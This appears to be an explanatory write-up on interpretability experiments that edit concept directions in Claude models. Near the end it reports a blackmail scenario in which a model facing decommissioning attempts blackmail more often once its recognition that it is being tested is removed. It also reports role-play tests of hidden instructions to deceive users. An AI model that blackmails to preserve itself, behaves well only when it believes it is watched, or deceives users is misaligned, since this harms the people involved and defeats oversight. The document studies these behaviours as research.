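The problem grows as the model writes, because each sampled word becomes part of the input for the next. A model that never writes "this is a test" may behave differently for that reason alone, whatever its middle layers represent. Nanda still expects part of the effect on blackmail to be real, since the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in responses that didn't mention a test. Repeating the ablation only at L38 to L54 would help separate the two explanations, because in the naming test the model could still say the word after an edit to those layers.

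## How often do edits redirect the model's answer?

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. One example proves only that such an edit can work, and researchers tend to show examples that do. The team therefore tested swaps on larger sets of questions to measure how often they succeed.

### Two-hop questions

One set contained 50 two-hop prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that the prompt never states. For each prompt, the researchers picked a random replacement from the same category and swapped the two concepts' lens coordinates. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that follows from the replacement became the model's most likely next token. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

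The criterion is strict, because a swap that lifts the new answer only to second place counts as a failure.

Fifty prompts leave a wide margin of error. With one trial per prompt, 70% means 35 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 81%. For Haiku 4.5 the range is 40% to 67%, so its lower score may partly be chance. The choice of questions also matters, since the same kind of swap succeeded 60% of the time on another set of 90 two-hop prompts.

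Swaps along Jacobian lens vectors work much less often when the intermediate concept is a word of several tokens. The researchers tested this on 112 pairs of concepts, 59 of them with multi-token names. Swaps with the template lens, which has vectors for whole words, succeeded about equally often regardless of how many tokens the word had. Multi-token words can't explain the failures on the original 50 prompts, because all the intermediate concepts in those prompts were single tokens.

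### One swap for many questions

If later layers share a single representation of a country, the same edit should change the answer to any question about that country. Gurnee and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.5's representation of France with that of China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The model answered each prompt as if it were about China. Since the edit was identical every time, the differences between the answers must come from how later layers used it.

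The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four concepts, which can be swapped in 12 ways, and four types of question, making 48 trials per category and 192 in all. Swaps at normal strength succeeded in 76 trials (40%), and swaps at double strength succeeded in 101 (53%).

These averages hide large differences between categories:

| Category | Successes at normal strength |
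|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |

Swaps succeeded more often for months than for animals, where they rarely worked. After most failed swaps, the model still correctly answered the original question, but the answer for the replacement often appeared further down its list of candidate answers. The edit had apparently moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough, which fits the gain from doubling the edit's strength.

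### Why the concept's strength before the edit matters

Swaps failed mainly where the original concept was weak in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues measured this strength as "workspace loading", the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's lens vector in an unedited forward pass, averaged over the concept's position and the position where the model answers. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

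Part of this relationship follows from the swap formula. If the lens coordinates are 4 for the original concept and 1 for the replacement, a swap moves 3 units from one to the other. If they are 0.5 and 0.3, it moves 0.2. When the original concept is weak, the edit is therefore small, and its failure to change the answer doesn't show whether later layers would respond to a larger one. Adding a fixed amount of the replacement's vector would test that.

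The researchers offer two explanations for the number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the J-space along directions that don't match the vectors for the number tokens.

The swaps on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 suggest that whether a swap works depends on where the number comes from. Swaps worked for 21 and 42, which Sonnet 4.5 had to calculate, but not for 4 and 17, which the prompt states. Swapping the 7 made the corresponding answer much more likely, but 49 remained the most likely answer. Appearing in the prompt can't by itself explain low loading, though, because the prompts also state the countries, and those swaps nearly always worked.

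### Do Jacobian lens vectors work better than the others?

All three lenses assign a direction to every word, so researchers can make the same edit with each. On multi-hop questions, ablating Jacobian lens vectors had about twice the effect of ablating vectors from the other two lenses. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts at normal strength, swaps made with the Jacobian lens redirected the answer substantially more often than swaps made with the others in all three Claude models.

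The ablation result is partly due to how the lens is built. A Jacobian lens vector is an average slope, so by construction the output is sensitive to changes along it. Removing the activation's component in that direction may change the output a lot even if the model doesn't store the concept there.

The swap is better evidence because it succeeds only if the model gives a specific new answer. The "spider" and "ant" vectors are built from slopes that describe what makes the model say those two words, and nothing in their construction favours 8 or 6. A remaining weakness is that edits at the same nominal strength can differ in size from lens to lens.

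Even the best of the three lenses only approximates the directions the model uses. In the early workspace layers, Gurnee and colleagues compared lens vectors with the 1% of sparse autoencoder features whose lens readouts were most concentrated on a few words. The next MLP amplified these features even more than it amplified the lens vectors. They suspect these features are closer to the model's own directions because the features don't have to correspond to single tokens.

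### How much of a concept's effect comes from the J-space?

Even when a swap along a lens vector succeeds, another direction for the same concept might work just as well. To test this, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, which they call a probe. For "China", they averaged activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts.

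They split each probe into its J-space part, which is a combination of 25 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. They then repeated the swaps on the 90 two-hop prompts, using one part at a time.

They also used this kind of split in the experiment where the model chooses an item in a category and names it. There, the J-space part combined 16 lens vectors and accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance. They scaled all the edits to the same size and counted an edit as successful if the replacement reached the model's top five answers.

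| Direction of the swap | Two-hop questions: new answer ranks first | Naming an item: replacement in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors of the two words | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates clamped | 6% | 0% |

The J-space part of the probe redirected two-hop answers more than twice as often as the remainder, although it accounts for far less of the probe. Clamping the lens coordinates to their clean-pass values removed most of the remainder's effect.

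The naming results are less surprising because the lens finds directions that make the model more likely to say a word, and the task is to say that word. Two-hop questions also require the model to use the concept in a further step.

Clamping every token in the J-space part of the probe could exaggerate the fall from 28% to 6%. If the J-space part for "China" includes "Beijing", clamping also holds down the answer to a question about China's capital. The same overlap would help the J-space part reach 61%. Averaging over different questions should reduce the problem, because the answers differ while the country stays the same, but words closely tied to a country could still remain after averaging.

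### Does the edit smuggle in the answer?

A swap could also succeed because the vector for "ant" contains a little of the vector for "6". The main evidence against this is that swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

The gap makes sense if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs. Inserting "6" before the second step would have little effect, because later layers would still use "spider" to produce "8". Inserting "ant" at that point would change the number they retrieve. The comparison covers only Sonnet 4.5 and only trials in which the swap succeeded, so it doesn't show how the model handled the other questions.

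Nanda considers a subtler version of the objection in the *External commentary*. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne. It might link champagne to a general "Frenchness" and separately recognise that the question asks for a capital. Adding the two could give "Paris" without the model first identifying France. Replacing "France" with "China" would still change the answer, because it would replace Frenchness with Chineseness. This could also explain why one swap works across many questions about countries, since the model could produce a language or a continent by the same addition.

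Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for Claude. If "France" and "Paris" both merely reflected Frenchness, swapping either should work about equally well, but in Sonnet 4.5's workspace layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better. In his team's tests of Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, so the explanation remains possible for those prompts.

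The results of an experiment on decisions are harder to explain by word association. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then reply with one letter. At the prompt's final full stop, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, although both prompts mentioned both strategies.

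Without edits, the model answered A when happy and B when sad. Swapping the strategies between the two prompts reversed both answers. "Switch" has no obvious connection to the letter B, and Nanda says he has essentially no good alternative explanation. A history ending in B would make the test stricter, because the same edit should then produce the opposite letters.

### Could the edit work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use?

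An edit can also produce the right answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can happen when researchers replace an activation's component in a chosen subspace with the component from another run. The output may change as if the concept had changed, even though the edit has activated what the paper calls a "dormant parallel pathway".

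For example, suppose part of an activation consists of two numbers, (x, y), which are (1, 0) for a spider and (−1, 0) for an ant. No later layer uses x to answer this question. Later layers do use y, and a negative value makes them answer 6. In normal runs, though, y is always 0, and the model finds the number of legs in some other way.

Now a researcher exchanges the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1). For the spider, that component is (0.5, 0.5), and for the ant it is (−0.5, −0.5). Replacing one with the other gives

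(1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, −0.5) = (0, −1)

Since y is now −1, the model answers 6. The diagonal only combines a number the model doesn't use with one that normally stays constant, though it appears to hold the animal that the model uses. Exchanging x or y alone would have left the answer at 8.

Makelov and colleagues argue that researchers need more evidence before claiming that the edited subspace is the one the model uses, but they don't conclude that such edits are useless for interpretability.

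Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded to the paper in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their group includes a developer of distributed alignment search, a method that uses training to find subspaces of this kind. They object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They say even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces, but they credit the original paper with moving the field forward.

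Lens vectors have some protection against this problem because researchers compute them from general text, without reference to the questions on which they later test edits. A search that rewards a direction for changing the answer can settle on the diagonal for that reason alone.

Averaging could still produce a diagonal by accident. If the model uses x in half of all contexts and y in the other half, the average slope points along (1, 1), even though only y matters on the spider question. Being able to read the concept doesn't rule this out, because the activation (1, 0) already has a positive component along the diagonal.

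Most of the controls described so far don't address the problem of which pathway carried the effect. Swapping in a random direction tests whether any disturbance would have the same effect, and comparing the depths of two swaps tests whether the swap inserted the answer directly. Splitting a probe can even introduce the pathway problem. The difference between the two animals lies entirely along x, but splitting it into (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) gives both parts a y component.

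The clamping result is more helpful. Gurnee and colleagues swapped only the remainder of a probe, without directly editing the lens coordinates, yet most of the effect disappeared when they held those coordinates fixed. Later layers had apparently written the new concept into those coordinates, which they wouldn't do with a truly dormant direction. But an edit triggered this process too, so it isn't quite the same as observing the unedited model.

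Edits based on the whole difference between normal runs avoid the problem in the example, since y is 0 in both runs and drops out of the difference. The single-layer edits to the calculation in Opus 4.5 were of this type. Their results agreed with the lens readings, which supports what the readings show about when the model uses each number but doesn't test the lens vectors themselves.

### Removing the idea that a scenario is a test

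Edits can also change what a model decides to do. In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission the assistant that day. As the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

Gurnee and colleagues reviewed the lens's top 20 words across six versions of the prompt and ablated the 28 tokens that clearly referred to something artificial. They ran each version 30 times with the ablation and 30 times without it.

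| Outcome | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

If the ablation made no difference and all runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the ablated group would be about 1 in 10,000. Runs on the same prompt are probably not fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

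In the other 167 ablated runs, the model did not attempt blackmail and usually reasoned that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. Recognising the test was therefore only one reason it refrained.

The ablation probably did more than stop the model from writing words such as "fake". In about 52 of the unedited runs, the model didn't mention a test, yet it never attempted blackmail in them. If not mentioning a test were enough to cause blackmail as often as the ablation did, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 runs would be about 2%. The ablation may also have removed the model's unstated recognition that it was being tested.

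The researchers describe no control in which they removed 28 unrelated lens vectors from the same runs. Another of their experiments shows why such a control would be useful. They tested Haiku 4.5 on 100 role-play scenarios with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, and scored its responses from 0 for refusing and disclosing the instruction to 1 for promoting the hidden agenda. Training the model to write ethical reflections lowered its average score from 0.38 to 0.05.

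Ablating 63 vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.23. The same ablation also raised the original model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so more than half of the trained model's increase could come from an effect unrelated to the training.

### Replications on other models

Nanda reports that he and his collaborators replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. He finds the edits to intermediate steps, especially in the decision experiment and the multi-step calculation, more convincing than the readings. The team also found preliminary evidence that Chinese tokens with meanings such as "what does this mean", which appear in the readout, also affect how Qwen processes ambiguous sentences.

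In the replication's reading tests, the multi-hop results were weak, and the poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate. These failures affect how far the Claude success rates generalise. If a concept barely registers in the lens, a swap has little to exchange, so success rates on such prompts would probably be low too.

The other tests on open models provide less evidence about whether edits redirect an answer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* edited activations but measured only which words became more likely. *J-Space* and the failed replication on GPT-2 tested readings and made no swaps.
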